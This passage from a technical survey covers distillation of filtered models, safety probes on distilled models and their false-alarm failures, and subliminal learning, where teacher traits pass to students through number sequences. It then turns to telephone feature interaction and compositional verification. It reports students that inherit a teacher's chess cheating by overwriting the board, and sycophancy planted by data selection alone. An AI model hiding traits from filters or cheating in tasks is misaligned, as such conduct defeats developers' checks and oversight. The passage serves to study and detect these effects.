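Shang and colleagues also distilled one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* into Zephyr-7B, which already knew the biology that the filter had removed. After mathematics training, the student's score on a WMDP biology test barely moved, from 31.3% to 32.0%, while a version treated with the unlearning method RMU rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. But Zephyr began distillation with its old weights, as the bilingual student did, so it might still relearn quickly from biology texts, which the mathematics training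 didn't test.

### Probes that still work on distilled models

A student can also keep its own ability to recognise harm. A developer can test for this with a probe, a linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four pretrained models to separate the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. He then applied them unchanged to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

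He measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. AUC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 on the original models, and distillation changed it by between −0.011 and +0.010, even though the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. A probe's score, $w\cdot x + b$, depends only on how the activations $x$ vary along the probe's weights $w$, so changes at right angles to $w$ don't affect it.

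The probes were less reliable as alarms. With the original models, they wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and with the distilled models, 38% to 68%. Tsatsos didn't measure whether the models refused.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning can seriously weaken probes, although retraining the probe on the updated model recovered most of the loss. Shared ancestry seems to matter when reusing a probe on another model, as it does in merging. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes moved directly between Llama and Mistral had an average AUC of 0.497, no better than chance.

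A probe with a stable AUC can still become unusable at its old threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of prompts stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the models with ordinary public updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, while no AUC moved by more than 0.0058. In the nine tests of their first phase, resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts returned the rate to its target without any new labels.

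## Traits that pass from teacher to student through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire traits from its teacher that appear nowhere in the training text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on lists of numbers took on the favourite animal of the model that wrote them. They called this subliminal learning and found that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Removing every mention of a trait from the training data therefore may not prevent the student from acquiring it.

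### The experiment and its controls

The experimenter gives a teacher a trait, usually with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) such as "You love cats". The teacher then continues short sequences of numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. A fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, trains on the remaining replies and then answers questions about its favourite animal.

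Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers, and the student in 91.1%. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference, chose them in 2.9%, so training on numbers doesn't produce the preference by itself. In a further comparison, the student's rate varied with the prompts the teacher answered, from 90.8% with number prompts to 63.1% with gibberish and 34.3% with medical questions.

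In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complex than a fondness for cats, which is harmless and can be produced with a one-line prompt. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered in random directions, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

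Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names. Skills can also pass from teacher to student. One student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to everyday instructions, while a control student scored 26.6%.

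However, transfer often fails. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their values. It learned part of the skill only when it trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities, the same kind of data the chess students used.

In Qwen, the original team found transfer for only four animals. By changing the LoRA rank, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also got transfer for eagles, owls and wolves, but never for dolphins. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reached nearly 100% for some animals with the 8-billion-parameter version. A failed transfer may therefore be due more to the training recipe than to the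 model.

### Why one step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about a single training step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core. Let $w_0$ be the starting weights that both models share, and $w_0 + d$ the teacher's weights. Let $f(w)$ list a model's outputs on all the training inputs, with derivative $J$ at $w_0$. If $d$ is small,

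$$f(w_0+d) - f(w_0) \approx Jd$$

The student starts at $w_0$ and tries to reduce $\tfrac12\|f(w) - f(w_0+d)\|^2$. The gradient there is approximately $-J^{\top}Jd$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top}J d$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's displacement is

$$d\cdot\Delta = \eta\, d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

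The step never points away from the teacher. It points partly towards the teacher unless $Jd = 0$, which means that the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs the student copies. The subject of the inputs plays no part in the argument, which is why unrelated data can work. (A KL loss puts a matrix with no negative eigenvalues between $J^{\top}$ and $J$, and the conclusion stays the same.)

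The result assumes a shared starting point, a small $d$ and one small step of plain gradient descent. It also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs. Sampled text gives the same gradient only on average, and filtering the text changes that average.

A student can also move towards the teacher's weights without acquiring the teacher's trait. Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with output gradient $J = (3, 1)$ and teacher weight change $d = (1, -2)$. Then $Jd = 1$, and the student's step is proportional to $(3, 1)$, which has a positive inner product with $d$. But the student raises the second weight, which the teacher lowered, so if the trait depends only on that weight, the student moves away from the trait. The result covers the trait if the teacher acquired it in one small gradient step, because $d$ then lies along the trait's gradient.

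The choice of optimiser also matters, because the guarantee can fail at the first step under Adam, which many of these experiments use. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, and its first step is about equally large for every weight. In this example, that step is proportional to $(1, 1)$, whose inner product with $d$ is −1.

### What happens over many steps

If $J$ never changed, the student's displacement after $n$ small steps would be

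$$\big[I - (I - \eta J^{\top}J)^n\big]\,d$$

and its inner product with $d$ would still never be negative. In a real network, $J$ changes as the weights move, and the linear approximation gets worse as the teacher moves further from $w_0$. Zhang and Chen observed this in small image classifiers. As they moved the teacher further from the start, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a teacher model to classify handwritten digits. The teacher also had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student trained only to copy those three outputs, on images of random noise, classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

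The gradients for copying and for classifying digits were aligned on 78% of steps, but only weakly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part at each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that weak but sustained alignment caused the transfer in their network. A milder defence, a penalty that keeps the student near its original outputs early in training and then fades, reduced accuracy only to 49.0%.

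Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this pattern. They split each step into a part that always favours the teacher's task and other parts that they assume, without proof, are noise that averages out to zero. The evidence for the many-step case is therefore still mainly experimental.

### Steering vectors or noise

Gradient alignment describes how training moves the weights, but not what a language model learns from the numbers. Two explanations from 2026 differ on this.

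Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns one direction in its activations. They average the shift that the trait prompt causes in the teacher's activations $h$ over many number prompts $x$:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Removing $v$ while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, and adding $v$ to a teacher with no trait prompt produced transfer. The student's activations shifted in a similar direction during training, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait. The theory also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, the traits that steering could induce in the original model tended to be the ones that students acquired, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

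Hadley and Gultepe agree that students of steered teachers learn a steering vector, but they found no such vector in students of prompted teachers. The two teams compared their students with different vectors, which may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", and a student could match the shift on number prompts without matching the shift on those requests. But they also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

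Their own explanation is that the numbers reflect accidental connections in the network. If the numbers instead reflected meaningful associations, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives, random noise in the weights should weaken the transfer. When they added the same noise to the teacher and the student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This counts against meaningful associations, though noise might also make a model easier to retrain in general. It doesn't count against the steering-vector explanation, because Blank and colleagues also think a vector affects the numbers in ways specific to each model.

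A single steering vector seems too simple to capture complex skills. In the random-network task, Dubiński and colleagues optimised a steering vector that matched the student on ordinary test inputs. On inputs outside the training distribution, the vector explained 11% of the variance in the correct outputs, compared with the student's 29%.

### Training settings and prompts

Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA because it peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained every weight. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found no such peak. Instead, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

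Full fine-tuning can also transfer traits, but it needs far more data than LoRA does. Penalising large weight changes strengthened the transfer, which counts against using regularisation as a defence. In the experiments described earlier, by contrast, a KL penalty kept emergent misalignment narrow.

Training on more data does not prevent transfer either. Feng and colleagues found that adding distinct examples increased it, while repeating a small set did not have the same effect. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing each student with one trained on data from a teacher without the trait.

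The effect can also depend on the system prompt used for testing. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt. It named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A developer who tested only without the prompt would have missed most of the change.

### Transfer without a shared starting point

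Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. In a digit experiment similar to Kitkana and Arora's, Li and colleagues got 75.2% accuracy when teacher and student started from the same weights and 9.5%, about chance, when they didn't. The one-step result gives a condition under which transfer should occur, but it doesn't rule out transfer when that condition isn't met.

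Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report transfer between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures. The table gives results for students trained on number sequences. It shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise among those students:

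| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

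"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining. In the one-step result, $w_0$ is the finished model just before fine-tuning, so only the two same-model rows share a starting point in that sense. Transfer in the other rows was always above chance, but usually much weaker than in those two.

The settings also differ from the original ones in ways that could matter. Cloud and colleagues mainly used chat models with a system prompt and counted their answers. Tang and colleagues used small models without instruction tuning, most with 160 million weights. They fine-tuned the teachers to prefer an animal and measured the probability of its name. They also tried many training settings and looked for transfer in any of them, which is a good way to show that transfer is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens in practice. The strongest transfer between different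 Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's language ability.

The signal that carries the trait may also differ between models. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer and OLMo students kept 5% to 36%. In GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the numbers across replies had removed most of the effect, so their order or context mattered more there.

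In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation on ordinary text. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's next-token probabilities include those for animal names, so the training signal is partly related to the trait. When the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss, almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

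Traits can therefore transfer without a shared starting point, but having one makes transfer through numbers much stronger. Choosing a teacher from another model family should reduce the risk without eliminating it.

### Finding the trait in the data or the student

Reading the data is a poor way to check whether they carry a trait. Cloud and colleagues tried model judges and in-context learning, in which a model sees the examples in its prompt, and neither identified the trait. The data still contain information about the trait, and the model that generated them can help recover it.

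Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt $s$ that makes the teacher's replies most probable under the original model:

$$\min_s\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_{w_0}(y\mid x, s)\big]$$

With unlimited unfiltered data, the teacher's actual prompt minimises this loss, because the model given that prompt has exactly the teacher's probabilities. SALVE first optimises a prompt made of numbers instead of words, then has the model put it into words. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did.

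SALVE also recovered the trait from data that had hardly changed the students trained on it. Some of those students acquired the trait when Hu and colleagues trained only the part of the model that turns tokens into vectors. A student that doesn't acquire the trait is therefore weak evidence that the same data will be safe for training another student.

SALVE also worked on a dataset made by selecting existing examples. Hu and colleagues used a small model to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs, keeping those that fitted a prompt asking for extreme sycophancy. Training on these pairs made several unrelated models more sycophantic, and SALVE often recovered prompts that described the trait. Hu and colleagues added no new text, so the selection alone carried the trait. They have so far tested SALVE only on datasets built to contain such effects, and a single prompt may capture only the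 strongest of them.

Another approach looks at the weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher. They assume that the trait changes the weights in much the same way each time, while useful skills vary. With $\bar\Delta$ as the average weight update and $S$ as the covariance of the updates, they estimate the trait's direction as

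$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

Amplifying this direction made the models mention the hidden animal in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the preference with little loss of skill. The formula always returns some direction, so researchers can use it to identify possible traits to investigate but not to prove that there are none. Its main assumption may also be too strong, given how much transfer varied between number prompts and medical questions.

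Inspecting only the finished student can reveal some traits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares a student with other students trained without the trait. This comparison revealed traits that amount to favouring a single token, but the same detection and removal method failed for a broader behaviour.

The training data are therefore only part of the evidence a developer needs when checking a derivative model. Two sets of number sequences can pass the same filter and still produce different students, so the record should include which model wrote or selected the data and what traits that model had. As with emergent misalignment, it helps to compare the student with a control, here one trained on the unmodified teacher's replies to the same prompts.

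Tests for transferred traits should include open-ended tasks as well as direct questions. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

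## Telephone features: parts that work alone and fail together

Some of the failures described so far came from combinations. The grader lost most of its skill after researchers merged it with the refuser, and chat templates did most of their damage when teacher and student both used one. Telephone engineers have treated failures of this kind as an important problem since the early 1980s, according to *About Feature Interaction*, an overview by the computer scientist Pamela Zave. They call it feature interaction when the presence of one part of a system changes how another behaves.

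A feature is an addition to a basic service, often an optional one, such as call waiting or voice mail. In her *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), Zave dates features to the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches. She describes a system as

$$B + F_1 + F_2 + F_3 + \dots$$

where $B$ is the basic service, each $F_i$ is a feature, and $+$ is whatever operation combines them. A telephone system can have more than a thousand features, as Jo Atlee (2015) points out in the lecture *Feature Modularity*. Different developers usually write them at different times and test them alone. But all of them modify the same service, a conversation between people, so they often get in each other's way.

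### Two calls that go wrong

In one of Zave's examples, Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, and Carol blocks calls from Alice. Alice dials Bob, so the call starts with Alice's number as its source and Bob's as its destination. Bob's forwarding feature changes the destination to Carol's number. It also changes the source to Bob's number, because Bob is responsible for this leg of the call. Carol's blocking feature then checks the source against her list. Bob isn't on it, so Alice's call goes through.

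Both features worked as designed. Blocking identifies the caller by the source address, so it fails when another feature rewrites that address. The same rewriting can also break Call Return, which dials the last caller. If Carol misses the call and uses Call Return, the system dials Bob, whose forwarding sends the call back to Carol.

In the second example, a traveller uses a credit-card calling feature to phone his voice mail, where he has to press "#" as a command. The card feature treats "#" as an instruction to end the current call and start another on the same account, so when he presses the key, he loses the connection to his messages. Bell solved this by giving the card feature a new signal, "#" held for at least two seconds, as Bredereke explains in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*.

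These faults are mostly a nuisance, but the same pattern can be dangerous elsewhere. Atlee cites the 2010 Toyota Prius, whose hybrid braking system interacted with its anti-lock brakes. Once the anti-lock system had activated, braking force dropped and the car took longer to stop. Drivers reported 62 crashes and 12 injuries.

### Defining an interaction

Let $\varphi_1$ be the requirement that feature $F_1$ is supposed to meet, and let $\models$ mean "satisfies". Then $F_2$ interferes with $F_1$ if

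$$B + F_1 \models \varphi_1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad B + F_1 + F_2 \not\models \varphi_1$$

In the first example, $F_1$ is Carol's blocking, $F_2$ is Bob's forwarding, and $\varphi_1$ is the requirement that Carol's phone never rings for a call from Alice. The first condition excludes broken features, which would otherwise seem to interact with everything. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) use a symmetric version in the review *Feature Interaction*. They ask whether the combination satisfies both $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ when $F_1$ alone satisfies $\varphi_1$ and $F_2$ alone satisfies $\varphi_2$.

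Whether the features interact depends on the wording of the requirement. Suppose Carol's requirement is "no call with Alice's number as its source makes the phone ring". The combined system satisfies this because the forwarded call has Bob's number as its source, even though Carol is talking to Alice. A formal check would therefore find no interaction, because it can only find violations of the requirements its users have written down.

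The definition also shows why a proof about one feature may not last. In ordinary logic, a conclusion stays true when one adds assumptions, but adding a feature can make a true statement about the system false, which logicians call non-monotonic behaviour. Freephone service, for example, changes who pays for a call, so "the caller pays" is no longer true in general. Atlee quotes Zave as saying in 2001 that she couldn't think of a single interesting statement that would hold for a system with all the public network's features.

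### Interactions that users want

Zave objects that most writing on the subject treats every interaction as a fault. Suppose Bob has both voice mail and forwarding for when his line is busy, and the system always applies the available feature with the higher priority. If forwarding ranks higher, voice mail doesn't record a message that it would have recorded without forwarding. This meets the definition of an interaction given above, but the designers intended it.

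The priority rule also lets developers add features without editing the old ones. Let $E_1$ be the condition that turns on voice mail and $E_2$ the condition that turns on forwarding. Without the rule, whoever adds forwarding has to change voice mail's condition from $E_1$ to "$E_1$ and not $E_2$", and someone must make a similar change for every later feature that handles busy lines.

Sometimes the software alone can't show whether an interaction is good. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, a call for Alice should go on to Carol's phone, because that is where Bob is. But if Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary, and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should stop at Bob's phone. The forwarding settings are the same in both cases, and only the people involved know which result is right.

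### Too many combinations to test

With $n$ optional features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n$ ways to turn the features on or off. Twenty features give 190 pairs and 1,048,576 combinations, all but 21 of which have at least two features on. At one minute per test, testing the pairs would take just over three hours and testing every combination about two years. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs and far too many combinations to test.

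Interactions between pairs of features are common. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (1996), Nancy Griffeth of the telephone research company Bellcore examined eight ordinary features, including call waiting, three-way calling and emergency calls. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had documented interactions, with 37 interactions in total.

Testing only pairs would miss interactions that need three or more features. In *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013), Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues looked for these in four large programs. In the Linux kernel, they found code whose inclusion depended on more than 30 settings at once. Such code shows only that developers had to handle a particular combination, not that anything went wrong. Interactions among many features were rare in the GCC compiler's faults and in changes to the Apache web server's speed. They caution that these results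 may not generalise. Studying mature programs may also understate the problem, because their developers have already fixed many interactions.

### What engineers learned to do

At first, engineers settled interactions by hand. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989) describes working out how a new service should behave with each existing feature in turn. Automatic Callback, for instance, was unavailable when the busy person had call waiting, unless another caller was already waiting. Rules like this accumulate as engineers add features. *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems* (Cameron and Velthuijsen, 1993) reviewed the alternatives and found that every approach was only a partial solution.

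One way to find interactions is to check written specifications before anyone installs the features. Engineers describe each feature and its requirements in a formal language, and a program called a model checker searches for violations among the states that the combined system can reach. Apel and colleagues give an example from e-mail, in which one feature encrypts messages and another forwards them automatically. If the forwarding computer lacks the final recipient's key, it sends the decrypted message on in plain text. A checker can find this fault using only the requirement that any message arriving encrypted must also leave encrypted, provided that it examines the two features together.

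Writing the specifications is useful in itself because it forces developers to state their assumptions. But the number of states grows so quickly that few of the methods Calder and colleagues reviewed could search them all. Many teams therefore began with a quick filter that removed unlikely combinations, then studied the rest more carefully.

Testing features in combination needs less formal work. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes two add-ons for the blogging program WordPress. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley face. If the smiley add-on runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. The weather add-on's developer can write a test that should pass whatever else is installed, and run it with other add-ons present.

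Engineers can also prevent some interactions by isolating the parts. Android keeps apps out of each other's files and internal data and makes them communicate through channels that the operating system controls. Complete isolation is rarely practical, though, because many features are useful only if they work together.

Distributed feature composition, which Michael Jackson and Zave published in 1998, uses a fixed order instead. A call passes through a chain of features, and each one can act on what it receives before passing the call on. Features need no information about each other, two of them never react to the same event at once, and their order in the chain sets their priority. Atlee's main criticism is that the order resolves conflicts only implicitly. An engineer can't tell from one feature's code which conflicts it wins.

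The order alone doesn't prevent the fault in Alice's call to Carol, which came from changing an address. Zave's *Ideal Address Translation* (2003) gives rules for organising features that change addresses. The rules have provable properties, and developers can add new features without changing old ones. Distributed feature composition also worked outside the laboratory. Zave's page *Distributed Feature Composition* refers to two major telecommunication systems built with it and to a 2010 evaluation based on 12 years of experience.

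Other methods resolve conflicts while the system is running. A program called a feature manager can detect when two features try to handle the same event and choose between them, or the features can negotiate. For example, three-way calling and call waiting both use a brief press of the telephone's hook, and Griffeth reports that the network usually dealt with such clashes by switching one feature off while the other was active. Many run-time methods end the call. Calder and colleagues think this may be reasonable, since losing a call does little harm and a more sophisticated solution could be slow or confusing.

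A good default depends on the domain. If several systems in a car request different speeds, the car can always use the lowest one. That rule works even for conflicts its designers didn't foresee, but only because a lower speed is usually safer.

### What remained unsolved in 2002

Calder and colleagues found little evidence that the problem was under control after a decade of workshops. Researchers had mostly tested their methods on interactions they already knew about and published few industrial results. New features nearly always required changes to the basic service, which most formal methods handled badly. Methods that worked at run time often lacked the information to make a good choice, and those that used information collected in advance worked poorly when other companies added features.

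Standard message formats don't solve the problem either. Two features can write a source address in the same format, but one may use it for the original caller and the other for the person who forwarded the call. Calder and colleagues argue that developers need to specify what messages mean, which is much harder.

They also expected competition to make the problem worse. Companies were starting to sell services on each other's networks and had commercial reasons to keep the details private. Nobody had settled who would be responsible when two companies' services failed together. Still, Calder and colleagues did not accept that the research had failed, because it had produced better tools and a clearer understanding of why features interact.

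### Components without specifications

Machine learning adds another difficulty. Kästner and colleagues compare it with a tax program with separate parts for income, deductions and the final report. Each part's output is either right or wrong for the input it received. The tax return is right if every part is right, and a developer can trace an error in the return to the part that caused it. Correcting one part may expose a mistake in another but shouldn't make the program less correct.

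Developers often use machine learning because they can't write down such rules. They measure how often a model is right on a set of examples and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. These averages are hard to combine. Suppose a system works whenever its three parts are all right, and each part is right for 95% of the inputs it receives in use. The system then works at least 85% of the time. But developers usually measure each part on a separate test set, whereas in use the second part receives the first part's output, including its mistakes. The second part may then be right less than 95% of the time, and the system could work less than 85% of the time.

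Kästner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image-captioning system of three learned models, which Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017. A detector lists the objects in a picture with a confidence score for each. A language model generates 500 plausible sentences from that list, without access to the picture. A ranker then compares the sentences with the picture and selects one.

For a picture of a teddy bear on a keyboard, the detector wrongly reported a computer with a confidence of 0.91 and correctly reported glasses with a confidence of only 0.63. The system's caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The researchers then corrected the detector's output by hand, removing the computer and setting the confidence for everything actually present to 1.0. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, though the detector's list did not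 include a person.

The likely explanation, according to Kästner and colleagues, is that the higher score for glasses favoured sentences that mentioned them, and the language model rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses. This one picture shows that improving a part can make the whole system worse, but not how often that happens.

It is also unclear which part to blame. Inventing a person would be a bug in a tax program, but no rule forbids the language model here from adding objects, and doing so sometimes compensates for an object the detector missed. In another case, the system described a blender on top of a cake. The detector had reported a blender that wasn't there, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence despite the detector's low confidence.

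Kästner and colleagues don't consider this a completely new problem, because most ordinary software also has informal or incomplete specifications and people still build large systems from it. They recommend testing whole systems, writing down whatever partial requirements developers can state, and planning for interactions from the start.

### When the features are changes to weights

Part of their advice assumes that learned components communicate through limited messages and don't modify each other's internals. This holds for the captioning system, where an engineer can inspect the detector's list or correct it by hand, but not for fine-tuning or merging. Two task vectors change the weights of the same network, with no message between them to inspect.

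The definition of interaction still works. Apel and colleagues treat features as independent with respect to a measure such as speed if their separate effects simply combine, for example by adding up. Let $f(w)$ be a model's score on some behaviour. For two task vectors $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ added to weights $w_0$, the departure from adding up is

$$I = f(w_0+\tau_1+\tau_2) - f(w_0+\tau_1) - f(w_0+\tau_2) + f(w_0)$$

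This has the same form as the calculation for chat templates in distillation. If $f$ is smooth and the task vectors are small,

$$I \approx \tau_1^{\top} H\, \tau_2$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $w_0$. The cosine similarity between task vectors depends on $\tau_1^{\top}\tau_2$ instead, so it can be zero when $I$ is not. In the earlier example of a two-layer model with perpendicular task vectors, $I$ is 2.25.

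The two updates in that example share no weights, but they interact because one layer's output passes through the other. Reserving separate weights for each update would therefore not be enough to keep their effects separate, whereas keeping apps out of each other's files often stops them from interfering.

A value of zero for $I$ doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose a developer requires a refusal rate of at least 80%, and each of two updates alone lowers the rate from 95% to 85%. Both updates pass, but if $I = 0$, their effects add up exactly, so the combined model refuses 75% of requests and fails. A developer needs to check that the combined model meets the requirement, as well as whether the effects add up.

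The number of cases grows faster than for telephone features, because a feature is usually on or off, but a merge can apply each task vector at any strength. With twenty task vectors and only five strengths for each, including zero, there are about 95 trillion possible merges. When someone fine-tunes a model on several datasets in succession, the order can matter too.

Fixed priorities are hard to apply to merging because a sum of task vectors has no order. TIES does set a kind of priority for each weight, but it bases this on the size of the changes rather than their purpose. Protecting refusals would require knowing which weight changes support them, and the overlap check that Ma and colleagues tried can't reliably show that.

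Developers can restore an interface between models by keeping them separate and combining their outputs. A service could run two models and refuse a request whenever either model does, much as a car uses the lowest of several requested speeds. This takes more computation, and the service would refuse every harmless request that either model wrongly refuses. It also protects only users of that service.

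A feature can sometimes also be switched off. Leaving out a LoRA adapter stored in its own file restores the original weights exactly. But if someone has trained the combined model further, subtracting the adapter doesn't undo its influence, because that training started from weights that included it.

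## What can be proved about a whole from its parts

Testing can find feature interactions, but it can't rule them out when there are too many combinations to try. In compositional verification, practitioners instead prove a fact about each part separately and then derive a fact about the whole. They want modular guarantees, which they can establish for a single part and which still hold, without a new check of the whole, after someone combines that part with others or changes it within stated limits.

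### Runs, properties and environments

A proof about a system needs a mathematical description of what the system can do. Lamport (1998), in *Composition*, begins with a clock that shows only the hour. Its state is the number on the display, and a run is an infinite sequence of states, such as

$$11 \to 12 \to 1 \to 2 \to \cdots$$

A property is a set of runs. A system that halts is treated as repeating its last state forever. Let $R$ be the set of runs a system can produce. The system satisfies a property $P$ when $R \subseteq P$, so one can judge each run on its own.

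The description of the clock must allow steps in which the hour stays the same, because the clock may hang in a railway station where a signal changes between one hour and the next. A description of one part limits only that part's variables, so the runs of two parts combined are the ones that fit both descriptions, $R_1 \cap R_2$.

In formal verification, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as "the clock never skips an hour". If the display jumps from 3 to 7, the clock violates the property at that step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "the clock always moves to the next hour eventually". No finite observation can refute a liveness property, since a clock that has shown 3 for a year may still move to 4.

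Abadi and Lamport explain in *Composing Specifications* that every property combines a safety property, in the verification sense, with a liveness property. They add that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property in this sense. Specifications therefore need liveness too, for much the same reason that a test of refusals needs some harmless requests.

Few parts behave well in every environment. A circuit designed for inputs of 0 and 1 may do anything if a wire carries a voltage halfway between them. An assume-guarantee contract therefore pairs an assumption $E$ about the environment with a guarantee $M$ about the part. The assumption doesn't constrain the environment. A keyboard's designer can assume that nobody will press two keys at once but can't prevent it, and the guarantee no longer applies if someone does.

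Timing matters in the proofs. In Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, the guarantee has to outlast the assumption by one step. Write $E \triangleright M$ for this contract. It requires that for every $n \ge 0$,

$$E \text{ holds for the first } n \text{ states} \ \Rightarrow\ M \text{ holds for the first } n+1 \text{ states}$$

and also that $M$ holds for the whole run if $E$ does. The extra step costs the part nothing. A part can't predict that its environment is about to misbehave, so it could never safely break its own promise first.

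### The circular rule

Suppose that part 1 ensures $M_1$ as long as $M_2$ holds, and part 2 ensures $M_2$ as long as $M_1$ holds. Concluding from this that both $M_1$ and $M_2$ hold is circular and not valid in general, as Abadi and Plotkin point out in *A Logical View of Composition*. In ordinary logic, "$M_2$ implies $M_1$" and "$M_1$ implies $M_2$" are both true when $M_1$ and $M_2$ are both false.

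*Conjoining Specifications* tries the rule on two tiny processes that copy each other's variable forever. Both variables start at 0:

$$\text{process 1: } c := d \qquad\qquad \text{process 2: } d := c$$

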